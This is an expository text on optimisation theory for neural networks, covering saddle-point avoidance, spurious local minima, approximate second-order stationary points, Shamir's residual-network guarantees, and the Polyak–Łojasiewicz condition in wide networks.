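If most bad stationary points are saddles, the theorems above are useful only when training avoids saddles. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero, provided the loss is twice continuously differentiable with an L-Lipschitz gradient and the step size is below 1/L.

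On a quadratic, each gradient step multiplies the displacement from the saddle along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the displacement grows, so a run converges to the saddle only if it starts with no displacement in such directions. On the double well x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, the runs that converge to the saddle are those that start exactly on the line y = 0.

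For a general loss, the exceptional points near the saddle lie on a curved surface. The stable manifold theorem, a result about dynamical systems, implies that this surface has fewer than d dimensions and hence zero volume. A run that starts far away could still land on the surface after many steps, so the proof also needs the step size η to be less than 1/L. Two different points w and w′ then cannot move to the same place, because ‖w − w′‖ would have to equal η‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖, which is at most ηL‖w − w′‖ and so less than ‖w − w′‖. The gradient step therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, so running the step backwards from a set of zero volume gives another set of zero volume. The starting points that reach the surface after 0, 1, 2 or more steps form a countable union of such sets, which also has zero volume.

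The proof uses L only to limit the step size and does not use ρ. It does not bound the number of steps, and a run can spend a very long time near a saddle before leaving. It also does not show that the run converges. A run that goes to infinity, as on Josz and Li's matrix-completion loss, satisfies the theorem trivially because it has no limit. Lee and colleagues list conditions that ensure convergence, one of which requires that the stationary points are isolated and that, for every c, the region where the loss is at most c is closed and bounded. The two-weight network fails both parts of this condition, because its minima form the unbounded curve vw = 1.

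The saddles have to be strict. On x⁴/4 + x³/3, gradient descent with small steps converges from any positive start to the non-strict saddle at 0, where the function is higher than at its minimum, x = −1. If the start is uniformly random between −1 and 1, half of all runs converge to this saddle.

Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles and that deeper ones also have non-strict saddles. The avoidance theorem does not directly apply to networks with one hidden layer, because they have no global L and their saddles need not be isolated. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to such cases. So with small enough steps, on a region that training does not leave, gradient descent on such a network almost surely reaches a global minimum if it converges. This argument fails for networks with two or more hidden layers because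 the avoidance result does not cover non-strict saddles.

Other extensions cover more algorithms or larger step sizes. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers block coordinate descent and mirror descent, among other methods. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raises the limit on the step size from 1/L to 2/L, under a condition on the points where the gradient step has no smooth local inverse.

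In practice, most training is stochastic. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* that SGD avoids strict saddles, including ridges of them, with probability one from any starting point. This result relies on noise instead of a random start, so the noise must push in every direction. The step size must shrink in proportion to 1/nᵖ, where n is the step number and 0 < p ≤ 1. With a constant step size and persistent noise, SGD does not converge.

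They also prove convergence to a connected set of stationary points that share the same loss. Both results assume that the gradient is Lipschitz and has bounded length. They also assume that the region where the loss is below any given value is bounded, as is the region where the gradient is shorter than some positive ε. The two-weight network violates all of these conditions. Adding a penalty on v² + w² would bound the two regions but not the gradient.

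The noise assumption is also hard to reconcile with Soudry and Carmon's theorem, which requires fewer examples than weights. The noise from drawing examples at random is a combination of the gradients of the N individual examples, so when there are more than N weights, it has no component in some directions. Applying both results to the same run would require adding artificial noise.

### Bad local minima in small ReLU networks

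A run that avoids every saddle can still end at a bad local minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed this in a very simple setting. A target network adds up the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A second network, which adds up the outputs of n ReLU units, learns to imitate it. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the expected squared error over the input distribution, so there is no finite training set to overfit. When n is at least k, the second network can match the target exactly.

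For each k up to 20 and each n from k to 20, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random starts with step size 0.1, until the gradient for every unit had norm at most 10⁻⁹. They set aside the runs with a final loss below 0.001, which were probably close to a global minimum, and examined the rest.

| Units in the target (k) | Runs at a bad minimum, n = k | Runs at a bad minimum, n = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
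| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

At k = n = 20 the share was 94%. For networks with fewer than six units they found no bad minima.

A small gradient does not prove that a minimum is nearby, so Safran and Shamir certified the bad minima they found. At each point, or at one representative of each group of equivalent points, they bounded the gradient from above, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian from below, and the third derivatives nearby. They used exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors. The single-point argument of the previous section then shows that a true local minimum lies within about two millionths of each point, and a bound on how fast the loss can change shows that this minimum isn't global. They failed to certify the endpoints of only a few runs, at three of the network sizes. Their evidence against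 "every local minimum is global" therefore depends on bounds of a kind that theorems about local minima do not use.

In the bad minimum with six units, five of the learner's units each match one target unit closely and also lean towards the sixth target, while the learner's sixth unit points away from that target. The loss there is about 0.025, compared with about 1.0 for the best constant prediction, so the network has learned most of the target. For k = n = 20, the two losses are 0.033 and 3.4. The experiment refutes the claim that all local minima are global, but a theorem that they all have fairly low loss could still be true of these networks.

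It also does not contradict Soudry and Carmon, whose result is about a finite training set with fewer examples than weights. A larger learner helped here too. With n at least k + 2, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima in any of their runs, and they conjecture that one can prove there are none once n is sufficiently larger than k. They stress that the bad minima do not depend on the target's weight vectors being exactly perpendicular. Randomly chosen weight vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and the bad minima persist for almost all such targets.

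### Removing bad minima by sending them to infinity

A small change to the network and the loss can also remove bad local minima. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) show this in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* for any binary classification network that can classify all the training examples correctly. They add one exponential unit, a·exp(u·x + b), to the network's output and a penalty, λa²/2, to the loss. For a suitable smooth loss, such as a smoothed hinge loss, every local minimum is then global. At each of these minima a = 0, so the original network classifies every training example correctly without the extra unit.

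The proof multiplies the derivative with respect to a by a and subtracts the derivative with respect to b, which leaves λa². At a stationary point both derivatives are zero, so a = 0. Changing u and b then has no effect on the loss, so at a local minimum the derivative with respect to a must stay zero for all nearby values of u, which is possible only if every example has the lowest possible loss. *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extends the result to regression and multi-class classification, with one extra unit per output.

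The construction does not even need a network. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, start from any loss f(w) whose global minimum is zero and add two variables:

F(w, a, b) = f(w)(1 + (aeᵇ − 1)²) + λa².

The derivatives with respect to a and b are

∂F/∂a = 2f(w)(aeᵇ − 1)eᵇ + 2λa,

∂F/∂b = 2f(w)(aeᵇ − 1)aeᵇ.

At a stationary point both derivatives are zero. Multiplying the first by a and subtracting the second gives 2λa² = 0, so a = 0. The first then equals −2f(w)eᵇ, which is zero only if f(w) = 0. Therefore, at every stationary point of F, not only at every local minimum, w is a global minimum of f.

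The proof uses nothing about f except its minimum value, so it holds however hard f is to minimise. This suggests that the modified loss cannot help training much, and the gradient with respect to w confirms it. That gradient is ∇f(w) multiplied by 1 + (aeᵇ − 1)², so at every step w moves in the same direction as it would on the original loss, and only the step length changes. With very small steps, w follows the same path and gets stuck in the same bad minimum.

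Meanwhile b grows without bound and a shrinks toward zero. Suppose w is at a local minimum of f where the loss is 1, and let λ = 1. Along the curve a = e⁻ᵇ, the new loss is 1 + e⁻²ᵇ, which falls toward 1 as b grows but stays above it. At b = 10 the gradient has length 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00009, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The point is therefore approximately second-order stationary at ε = 0.0001, although F has no stationary point with positive loss. The second derivative with respect to a is about a billion there, so the step-size limit 1/L would be about a billionth. Stating the theorem in terms of ε, L and ρ, rather than exact local minima, would have revealed this problem.

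Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi write that in their construction the bad minima move to infinity, and they leave it to the reader to judge whether removing them this way is "trivial, deep, or both". Kawaguchi and Kaelbling had already described the case in which b diverges as a failure mode of their method. The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the limits of eliminating bad minima and notes that a decreasing path to infinity exists even for linear networks.

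Penalizing b² keeps b from escaping to infinity but undoes the benefit. If the penalty is small enough, any strict bad minimum of f becomes a bad local minimum of the modified loss, because the valley that led to infinity now has a lowest point. One can instead require a landscape theorem to rule out bad minima at infinity as well as ordinary ones. Josz and Li proved that deep linear networks under squared loss meet this requirement, so Kawaguchi's result for them does not hold merely because bad minima have moved to infinity.

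## The case for guarantees about approximate second-order stationary points

A theorem about local minima is of little use if training cannot reach one in a reasonable time. Training can fail to do so even on a very favourable landscape. Furman and colleagues proved that tree tensor networks have no bad valleys, meaning that from any weights that are not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. This holds for every target such a network can represent, including the parity functions, which gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps. So the absence of bad valleys cannot explain why training succeeds on other targets.

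One response is to prove the good property for every point where an algorithm may stop after polynomially many steps. The usual choice is the set of approximate second-order stationary points, which Shamir describes as one of the most general classes of points that gradient-based methods provably reach in that many steps.

### The robust strict-saddle property

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, asked what a loss must look like for SGD to find a local minimum efficiently. Their answer uses four positive constants. A function is (α, γ, ε, δ)-strict saddle if every point w meets at least one of these conditions:

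- The gradient at w has length at least ε.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w is at most −γ.
- A local minimum lies within δ of w, and within 2δ of that minimum every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least α.

Here a point counts as nearly stationary if its slope is below ε. Such a point must have downward curvature of at least γ unless a minimum lies within δ. The upward curvature α around each minimum keeps a noisy run from drifting away once it gets close.

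The double well x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has this property with α = 0.92, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The Hessian eigenvalue 3y² − 1 is below −0.5 where |y| is at most 0.4. Elsewhere, the gradient has length at least 0.1 except within 0.1 of the two minima. Both eigenvalues are at least 0.92 within 0.2 of a minimum.

On such a function, any point where the gradient is shorter than ε and every Hessian eigenvalue is above −γ lies within δ of a local minimum. An approximate second-order stationary point satisfies both conditions if its tolerance is below both ε and γ²/ρ (for the double well on the strip |y| ≤ 2, γ²/ρ is about 0.02). A theorem about local minima then extends to these points, with an error that depends on L and δ.

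Ge and colleagues also proved that SGD gets close to a local minimum if one adds a random vector to every gradient estimate, because the noise pushes SGD off saddles. They assume that the loss and the error in each gradient estimate are bounded, and that L and ρ are finite. Getting ten times closer to the minimum takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The step count also contains a polynomial in d and in the reciprocals of all four constants, so SGD can still take very long on a loss with a tiny γ.

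Merely having strict saddles is a much weaker property. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) restates the result that subtracting almost any small linear term from a smooth function makes all its saddles strict. Subtracting 0.0001x from x³, for instance, replaces the flat point at 0 with a local maximum near −0.006 and a local minimum near 0.006. But the second derivative at the maximum is only −0.035, which is above the threshold of −0.245 for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 6, so the maximum still passes the curvature test.

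Ge and colleagues proved the robust property for a loss they designed for orthogonal tensor decomposition, a step in fitting topic models and other models with hidden variables. The task is to recover k perpendicular unit vectors from a four-dimensional table of numbers built from them. Reordering the vectors or flipping their signs leaves the table unchanged, so with k = 10 there are about 3.7 billion equivalent solutions. This symmetry gives the loss exponentially many minima and saddles, but every local minimum is a valid decomposition.

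*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) then considered a symmetric low-rank matrix M = ZZᵀ in which each entry is observed with probability p. With a suitable penalty in the loss and a large enough p, every local minimum reproduces M. The required p falls roughly as one over the size of the matrix. Any rotation of a solution Z is also a solution, so for ranks above one the minima are not isolated and the condition on α fails. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (2017) therefore uses a version of the condition with three constants, which requires only that some minimum be close. Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of M. If the norm of the gradient is below a small ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below a fixed multiple of −σ, then the weights are within a fixed multiple of ε/σ of a solution.

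Neural networks also tend to have connected families of minima. The two-weight network fails the four-constant version because its minima form the curve vw = 1. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* argues that such assumptions can be too restrictive for models with more weights than necessary.

### Both guarantees for one residual network

Shamir's theorem on residual networks avoids this difficulty because it bounds the loss directly, without locating any minimum. His network computes

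w·(x + V f(x)),

where x is the input, f is an inner network of any depth and design, V is a matrix, and w is now only the vector of weights in the last layer. Setting V = 0 leaves the linear predictor w·x. He writes F for the loss, averaged over any distribution of data, and F_lin(w*) for the loss of the linear predictor with weights w*. The loss on each example must be convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, as squared and logistic losses are.

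All derivatives of F below are with respect to w and V, with the weights inside f held fixed, so the inner network can contain ReLU units. However, the known bounds on the number of steps needed to reach an approximate second-order stationary point assume that the loss is smooth in all the weights.

Shamir first bounds the gradient from below wherever w is not zero:

‖∇F‖ ≥ (F(w, V) − F_lin(w*)) / √(2‖w‖² + ‖w*‖²(2 + ‖V‖²/‖w‖²)).

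If the network does worse than some linear predictor, the slope is at least the difference in loss divided by a factor that depends on the size of the weights. The proof picks a direction in which to change the weights: w − w* for the last layer and w(w*)ᵀV/‖w‖² for V. Let ℓ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on an example. The gradient with respect to w is the average of ℓ′(x + V f(x)), and the gradient with respect to V is the average of ℓ′w f(x)ᵀ. Multiplying each by its part of the direction and adding gives the average of

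ℓ′ · (w·(x + V f(x)) − w*·x).

This is the derivative of the loss times the difference between the two predictions. Because the loss is convex, this product is at least the difference between the two losses. Dividing by the length of the direction gives the bound.

With ‖w‖ = ‖w*‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the denominator is √5, so a network whose loss is 0.1 above the linear predictor's has a gradient of length at least 0.045. The argument doesn't use L, ρ or curvature. But the bound weakens as w shrinks. With ‖w‖ = 0.01, it guarantees a length of only 0.001.

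At w = 0 the network outputs zero for every V, and the gradient can be zero even when a linear predictor would do better. Shamir shows that the Hessian then has a negative eigenvalue. Let q be the average of ℓ′f(x), and let g be the gradient of the linear predictor's loss at zero. The gradient with respect to w is g + Vq, and the gradient with respect to V is zero. By convexity, ‖g‖ is at least (F − F_lin(w*))/‖w*‖. So if w* has a lower loss than the zero prediction, g is nonzero, and g + Vq can be zero only if q is nonzero.

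The second derivatives with respect to V are all zero at w = 0, while the mixed derivatives with respect to w and V are the entries of q. This is the pattern that gave Soudry and Carmon their negative eigenvalue. Shamir also computes its size by reducing the problem to a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries b and 0 and off-diagonal entries ‖q‖, where b is a second derivative with respect to w. The lower eigenvalue λ satisfies

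‖q‖² = b|λ| + λ².

With b = 1 and ‖q‖ = 0.1, λ is only about −0.01. The negative curvature can thus be much smaller in magnitude than ‖q‖, so the guarantee for approximate points needs a tight curvature tolerance to rule out a q of this size.

At a local minimum, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the two bounds imply that F is at most F_lin(w*) for every w*. Every local minimum is therefore at least as good as the best linear predictor. Shamir's statement of this corollary assumes that F and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz on every bounded set, but the Lipschitz constants can have any values.

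The version for approximate points needs those values. Suppose that, on a convex region, ‖w‖ and ‖V‖ are at most B, and F, its gradient and its Hessian have Lipschitz constants G, L and ρ, respectively. The region must also contain the points obtained by setting w to zero.

| | Local minima | Approximate second-order stationary points |
|---|---|---|
| Where the guarantee holds | everywhere | where ‖w‖ and ‖V‖ are at most B |
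| Linear predictors it compares with | all | those with weights of length at most r |
| Possible excess over the best of them | none | (ε + ε^(1/4)) times a polynomial in B, r, G, L and ρ |
| Lipschitz constants | finite on every bounded set | G, L and ρ enter the bound |

The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice. The curvature test allows an eigenvalue as low as −√(ρε), and the possible excess loss at w = 0 grows with the square root of the eigenvalue's size. For points close to w = 0, Shamir moves to w = 0 and uses the Lipschitz constants to limit the resulting changes. If ‖w‖ is above √ε, the gradient bound limits the excess loss to roughly rB√ε.

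For ε^(1/4) to be 0.01, ε must be 10⁻⁸. With all five constants equal to 1, Shamir's explicit formula then limits the excess loss to about 0.02. For L = Δ = 1, the descent lemma allows up to 2 × 10¹⁶ steps before the gradient norm falls to 10⁻⁸, which would take more than 600 years at a million steps a second. If B and r are both 10 instead of 1, the limit on the excess loss rises to about 2, and lowering it to 0.02 again requires ε = 10⁻¹⁶.

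These worst-case figures come from points near w = 0. If a run ends with ‖w‖ = 1, and ‖V‖ and ‖w*‖ are at most 1, the gradient bound alone limits the excess to 0.022 at ε = 0.01. Measuring the last layer after training could therefore give a far better guarantee than the general theorem.

Shamir's results are for networks with a single output. For several outputs, where a matrix W replaces w, he proves a similar gradient bound if W has full row rank but leaves the remaining cases open. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) reports that Kawaguchi and Bengio later extended the result about local minima to several outputs.

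### Bad points far from the origin

The factor B would matter less if it only reflected a loose proof. Shamir shows with an example that large weights can really produce bad approximate points. Take one training example with input and target 1, and let the inner network multiply its input by a small fixed number κ. The loss is

F(w, v) = ½(w(1 + κv) − 1)².

The linear predictor with w = 1 and v = 0 has zero loss. At w = 0, v = −1/κ, the loss is ½, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues κ and −κ. If κ = 0.01, this point is (0, −100) and the smallest eigenvalue is −0.01. On the square where |w| and |v| are at most 200, ρ is at least 0.06, so the curvature threshold for ε = 0.01 is at most −0.024. The point therefore counts as an approximate second-order stationary point, even though it is a strict saddle and its loss is ½ higher than the linear predictor's.

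A smaller κ moves the saddle further from the origin and makes it flatter. Shamir notes that the gradient and the Hessian keep bounded Lipschitz constants on a square that grows with 1/κ and contains the saddle, so the difficulty comes from the saddle's distance from the origin. The example shows that a proof has to rule out gradient descent reaching the saddle, though not that this would happen from an ordinary start. Shamir could not rule it out for a general inner network, and he obtains a result about SGD only after changing the architecture.

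Penalizing large weights, the obvious remedy, can itself create bad local minima. For the loss (w(1 + v) − 1)² with the penalty (w² + v²)/4, Shamir finds one near w = −1, v = −1.6, where the penalized loss is about 1.05, compared with 0.15 at the global minimum and 1 at the origin. A weaker penalty would avoid this, but how weak it must be depends on κ. In a real network the inner function changes during training, so Shamir sees no way to choose the penalty in advance.

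In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) solved this problem for a more specific model, which predicts the next token of a text from the current token alone. Each of N tokens has an input vector and an output vector, both with m numbers, where m is smaller than N. The score of a possible next token is the inner product of its output vector with the current token's input vector. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them all together by gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, a penalty on their squared length.

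They measure success by the share of the avoidable loss that training removes, which is 0 for uniform guessing and 1 for the true probabilities. If m is at least a constant times √N, this share exceeds 7/8 at every step after the first 1/m of the run, with probability at least 1 − e^(−cm) for some constant c. With m = 1,000, that covers the last 99.9% of the steps. The guarantee requires the true table of log-probabilities to have bounded entries and low rank after centring.

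The proof first shows that weight decay confines the run to a region where the squared length of the weights is at most proportional to N. It then compares any point in this region with fixed weights that predict well. Rotating those fixed weights among the m embedding directions gives a direction along which the curvature of the loss is at most

C(N/m² + 1/m) + ε‖weights‖ − 2(excess loss over the fixed weights),

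where C is a constant. The first term is small when m is large compared with √N, because the total curvature of the softmax loss over all N scores for a token is at most 1. The second is small because the weights are bounded. A point with a large excess loss therefore has clearly negative curvature, and cannot be an approximate second-order stationary point. Since the loss in this argument includes the penalty, any local minimum that weight decay creates in the region must also predict well.

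The required tolerance is tiny. Choi and colleagues find that ρ grows at most as √N, and they set ε to a small constant times N^(−5/2). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, N^(−5/2) is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and 1/ε² is at least about 3 × 10²³. The theorem's step count is polynomial in N but far beyond any real run. The model also has no attention, and the theorem assumes exact gradients plus artificial noise. In their experiments, models trained with practical settings and sampled data also predicted well.

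Bad points can also be large in fine-tuning. LoRA adapts a trained model by adding a low-rank correction to its weight matrices and training only the correction. According to *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), a second-order stationary point is generally either a global minimum of low rank and small size or a bad point of high rank and large size. A good correction should be small because fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. If training ends at a bad point, the correction's large size and high rank make the failure easy to notice. This result is for exact second-order stationary points, so applying it after a finite run requires a further estimate.

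### Results for exact stationary points only

Shamir's network has only one residual block, while networks used in practice have many. Yun and colleagues studied a chain of L blocks, in which block l adds V_l f_l(U_l h) to its input h. The first block has no matrix U, and the last block is followed by a linear layer w.

Shamir's argument cannot be applied block by block, because a good network can make its intermediate representation worse before improving it. Their example with three data points shows this. The best linear fit on the raw inputs has a mean squared error of 0.32. In a network that fits the data perfectly, this error rises to 0.38 after the first block and falls to zero after the second.

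Their theorem needs two conditions instead. The outputs of the last block must vary in every direction, in the sense that a certain weighted average of h_L h_Lᵀ has full rank, and the rows of U₂, …, U_L together must not span the whole input space. Under these conditions, every stationary point where the loss is twice differentiable either does at least as well as the best linear predictor or has a Hessian with a negative eigenvalue.

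The condition on the rows guarantees that there is a direction of the representation that no block after the first takes as input. If w lies outside the span of the rows, setting the gradients with respect to every V_l to zero removes the contribution of each block in turn. The average of ℓ′x must then be zero, so by convexity no linear predictor does better. If w lies inside the span, the loss has negative curvature along a change to the weights in the unused direction, unless the same averages are zero.

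Yun and colleagues regard the full-rank condition as mild. The condition on the rows is more restrictive. With 784 inputs and one ReLU unit per block, it holds for up to 784 blocks, but a single square, invertible U₂ violates it. Yun and colleagues conjecture that stationary points are still good in that case. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the negative eigenvalue, so one cannot choose a tolerance at which the curvature test excludes the bad points.

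Newer work has the same gap. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses two ReLU units trained to match two others under squared loss. If both trained units have nonzero weights and the angle between the target units' weight vectors is below a threshold, every stationary point other than the global minimum has a direction of negative curvature. This result cannot extend to all larger networks of this kind, because Safran and Shamir found bad local minima starting at six units.

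*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum, but warns that gradient descent may still approach bad stationary points inside that set. For approximate stationary points, the exceptions can have positive volume. If the gradient is continuous, every bad stationary point has a small ball around it where the gradient is shorter than ε and the loss is almost as high, and almost all of that ball lies outside the zero-volume set.

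A curvature test does not always help either. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) examines a network that fits a linear target with the difference between two ReLU units' outputs, each multiplied by a trainable weight. All its stationary points are either global minima or non-strict saddles. These saddles are second-order stationary, so there can be no guarantee that every second-order stationary point of this network has a training loss close to the minimum.

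### Guarantees without a curvature test

A stronger requirement is that every approximate stationary point, including saddles, be good. Such guarantees exist, but they rely on conditions that rule out bad saddles.

Yun and colleagues prove one for residual networks whose blocks change their input only slightly. Suppose that block l adds a function that is zero at zero and has Lipschitz constant c_l, and that the derivative ℓ′ of the loss is at most M in size. If t is the best linear predictor, the loss at any stationary point exceeds that of t by at most

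M‖t‖((1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)···(1 + c_L) − 1) × (average length of an input).

For 100 blocks with c_l = 0.001, the factor in the large brackets is 0.105. With c_l = 0.01, it is 1.7.

This bound extends to approximate stationary points. By convexity, the excess loss over t is at most the average of ℓ′(w·h_L − t·x), which equals (w − t)·(average of ℓ′h_L) plus t·(average of ℓ′(h_L − x)). The average of ℓ′h_L is the gradient with respect to w, so a gradient of length ε adds at most ε‖w − t‖ to the bound. The resulting bound doesn't involve L or ρ, but it still depends on the weights. It also doesn't cover squared loss unless the predictions and targets are bounded, because otherwise the derivative has no limit M.

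For networks that square the output of each hidden unit, *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations* proves that if the target's weight matrix has full rank, every approximately stationary point where the learner's weight matrix W also has full rank is approximately a global minimum. This holds because the output is xᵀAx with A = WᵀW, and the squared loss is convex in A. If S is the gradient with respect to A, the gradient with respect to W is 2WS. When the smallest singular value of W is s and the gradient with respect to W has length at most ε, S has length at most ε/(2s). By convexity, the loss is then within ε‖A − A*‖/(2s) of the loss at the target's A*.

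A matrix W without full rank can be a bad stationary point, as W = 0 is. The preprint *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) shows that, with enough data, matrices without full rank have a loss above a fixed barrier proportional to the fourth power of the smallest singular value of the target's matrix. A run that starts below this barrier and never increases its loss therefore cannot end at such a matrix.

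A low training loss is weak evidence of good performance on new data unless there are enough training examples. *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that statistical guarantees usually cover only global minima, so it is unclear whether they explain how trained networks perform. In the later version, *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks*, Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2025) bound the statistical error of shallow linear networks at and near stationary points. These bounds match those for global minima up to logarithmic factors.

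Taheri and colleagues extend the result to shallow ReLU networks, but only for stationary points whose first-layer weights are nearly identical to the target's. This condition assumes much of what training is supposed to achieve, since finding the first layer makes the problem non-convex.

Their guarantees apply at and near exact stationary points. The descent lemma guarantees only a small gradient, and on a plateau the gradient can be small far from any stationary point. Applying their results to a finished run therefore requires a separate proof that the run ended near one.

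## The case for guarantees about the path of training

A training run visits only a tiny part of the loss landscape. Bad stationary points elsewhere don't matter if one can prove that a run from a random start stays away from them. Such a proof follows the weights from their starting values, so it doesn't have to cover every local minimum or every approximate stationary point.

The two-weight network, with loss f = (vw − 1)², is a simple case. The squared length of its gradient is exactly 4(v² + w²)f, so away from the origin the gradient can be small only where the loss is small. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, v² − w² never changes. If a run starts from v = 1, w = 0, then v² + w² stays at 1 or above, and the loss falls at least as fast as e⁻⁴ᵗ, where t is the number of steps times the step size. If a run starts with v = −w, then v² − w² is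 0, which gives no such lower bound, and the run converges to the saddle at the origin.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A loss with lowest value f* satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*).

Here μ compares the gradient with the excess loss and is unrelated to the eigenvalue margin of the Morse property. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace the condition to a 1963 paper by Polyak and give a short proof of what follows from it. With the descent lemma and step size 1/L:

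- If ‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ ε, then f(w) − f* ≤ ε²/(2μ).
- One step gives f(w′) − f* ≤ f(w) − f* − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L) ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(w) − f*).
- After k steps, the excess loss is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times its starting value.

If L = 10, the starting excess loss is 1 and μ = 0.1, every point with a gradient norm of at most 0.01 has an excess loss of at most 0.0005. Gradient descent reaches such a point within about 1,200 steps, whereas the descent lemma alone only guarantees reaching one within 200,000. The argument doesn't use ρ or a curvature test, but it requires the step size to be small enough for the descent lemma, a condition that training at the edge of stability violates.

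The condition allows non-convex losses and connected families of minima. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, whose second derivative drops to −4. The two-weight network's loss also satisfies the condition near its curve of minima, with μ at least about 4, although its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue wherever vw is slightly above 1.

If the condition holds everywhere, every stationary point is a global minimum. Karimi and colleagues point out that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not global minima, so the condition can hold only on part of their loss landscape. One then has to prove that training stays in that part.

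### Very wide networks

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove this for sufficiently wide networks under squared loss. Let F(w) be the vector of the network's outputs on n training examples, y the vector of targets, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The loss is ½‖F(w) − y‖² and its gradient is Jᵀ(F(w) − y), so

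‖∇f(w)‖² = (F(w) − y)ᵀJJᵀ(F(w) − y) ≥ 2λf(w),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix JJᵀ, called the tangent kernel. The PL condition therefore holds with μ = λ and f* = 0 wherever λ is positive. With fewer weights than examples, λ is always zero and the argument fails.

At a random start, λ generally has a positive value λ₀. Width keeps λ from falling much, because the second derivatives of the outputs shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of units in the narrowest hidden layer. Liu and colleagues show that λ stays above λ₀/2 within distance R of the start if these second derivatives are at most λ₀/(4G√n R), where G is an upper bound on how fast the outputs can change. To meet this condition, m must be at least proportional to nR²G²/λ₀².

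The distance R must be at least as large as the farthest the weights get from their starting point w₀ during training. Under the PL condition, gradient flow travels at most √(2f(w₀)/μ) from w₀. The initial loss f(w₀) is a sum over examples, so it usually grows in proportion to n, and R² then grows with n as well. If λ₀ and G stay the same, the required width therefore grows at least as n². The proof also establishes that the weights stay bounded, which Shamir's theorem on residual networks assumes.

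The proof assumes activation functions with two derivatives. This excludes ReLU, though Liu and colleagues believe that the result extends to it. A more serious limitation is that the weights may hardly change. In this "lazy" regime the network doesn't learn new features of the data, and Boursier and Flammarion (2025) warn in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that it can perform poorly on new data.

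Large models also often train on so many examples that no choice of weights fits them all. Liu and colleagues propose for this case that the condition be required only while the loss is above some threshold. They conjecture that many large systems meet this weaker requirement throughout training, but do not prove it.

### Stochastic gradient descent against linear predictors

Shamir obtains a guarantee for SGD without very wide layers by changing the residual network. Instead of w·(x + V f(x)), the new network computes

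w·x + v·f(x),

where v is a vector. The input now has a direct connection to the output, and the prediction is linear in w and v together. The inner network f can have any design, and its own weights train at the same time.

SGD draws a new example at each step. If an update takes the weights outside a fixed convex region, SGD moves them to the nearest point inside. Shamir assumes that (w, v) has length at most B in this region, and that the loss on any example changes at a rate of at most G as (w, v) changes. Shamir then proves that after T steps, with high probability, at least one iterate has an expected loss at most a constant times 1/√T above that of the best linear predictor in the region.

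The proof treats training as online learning, in which a learner faces a sequence of convex losses that an adversary may choose. At each step, the loss on the new example is convex in (w, v) with the inner network held fixed. The inner network changes between steps, but online learning allows the losses to change arbitrarily. A linear predictor u corresponds to the fixed choice w = u, v = 0, so its loss doesn't depend on the inner network. When the network does clearly worse than u, each gradient step brings (w, v) closer to (u, 0). Adding up these movements shows that, for a suitable step size, the network's average loss on the sampled examples exceeds that of u by at most 2BG/√T. Going from sampled examples to expected loss adds another term proportional to 1/√T.

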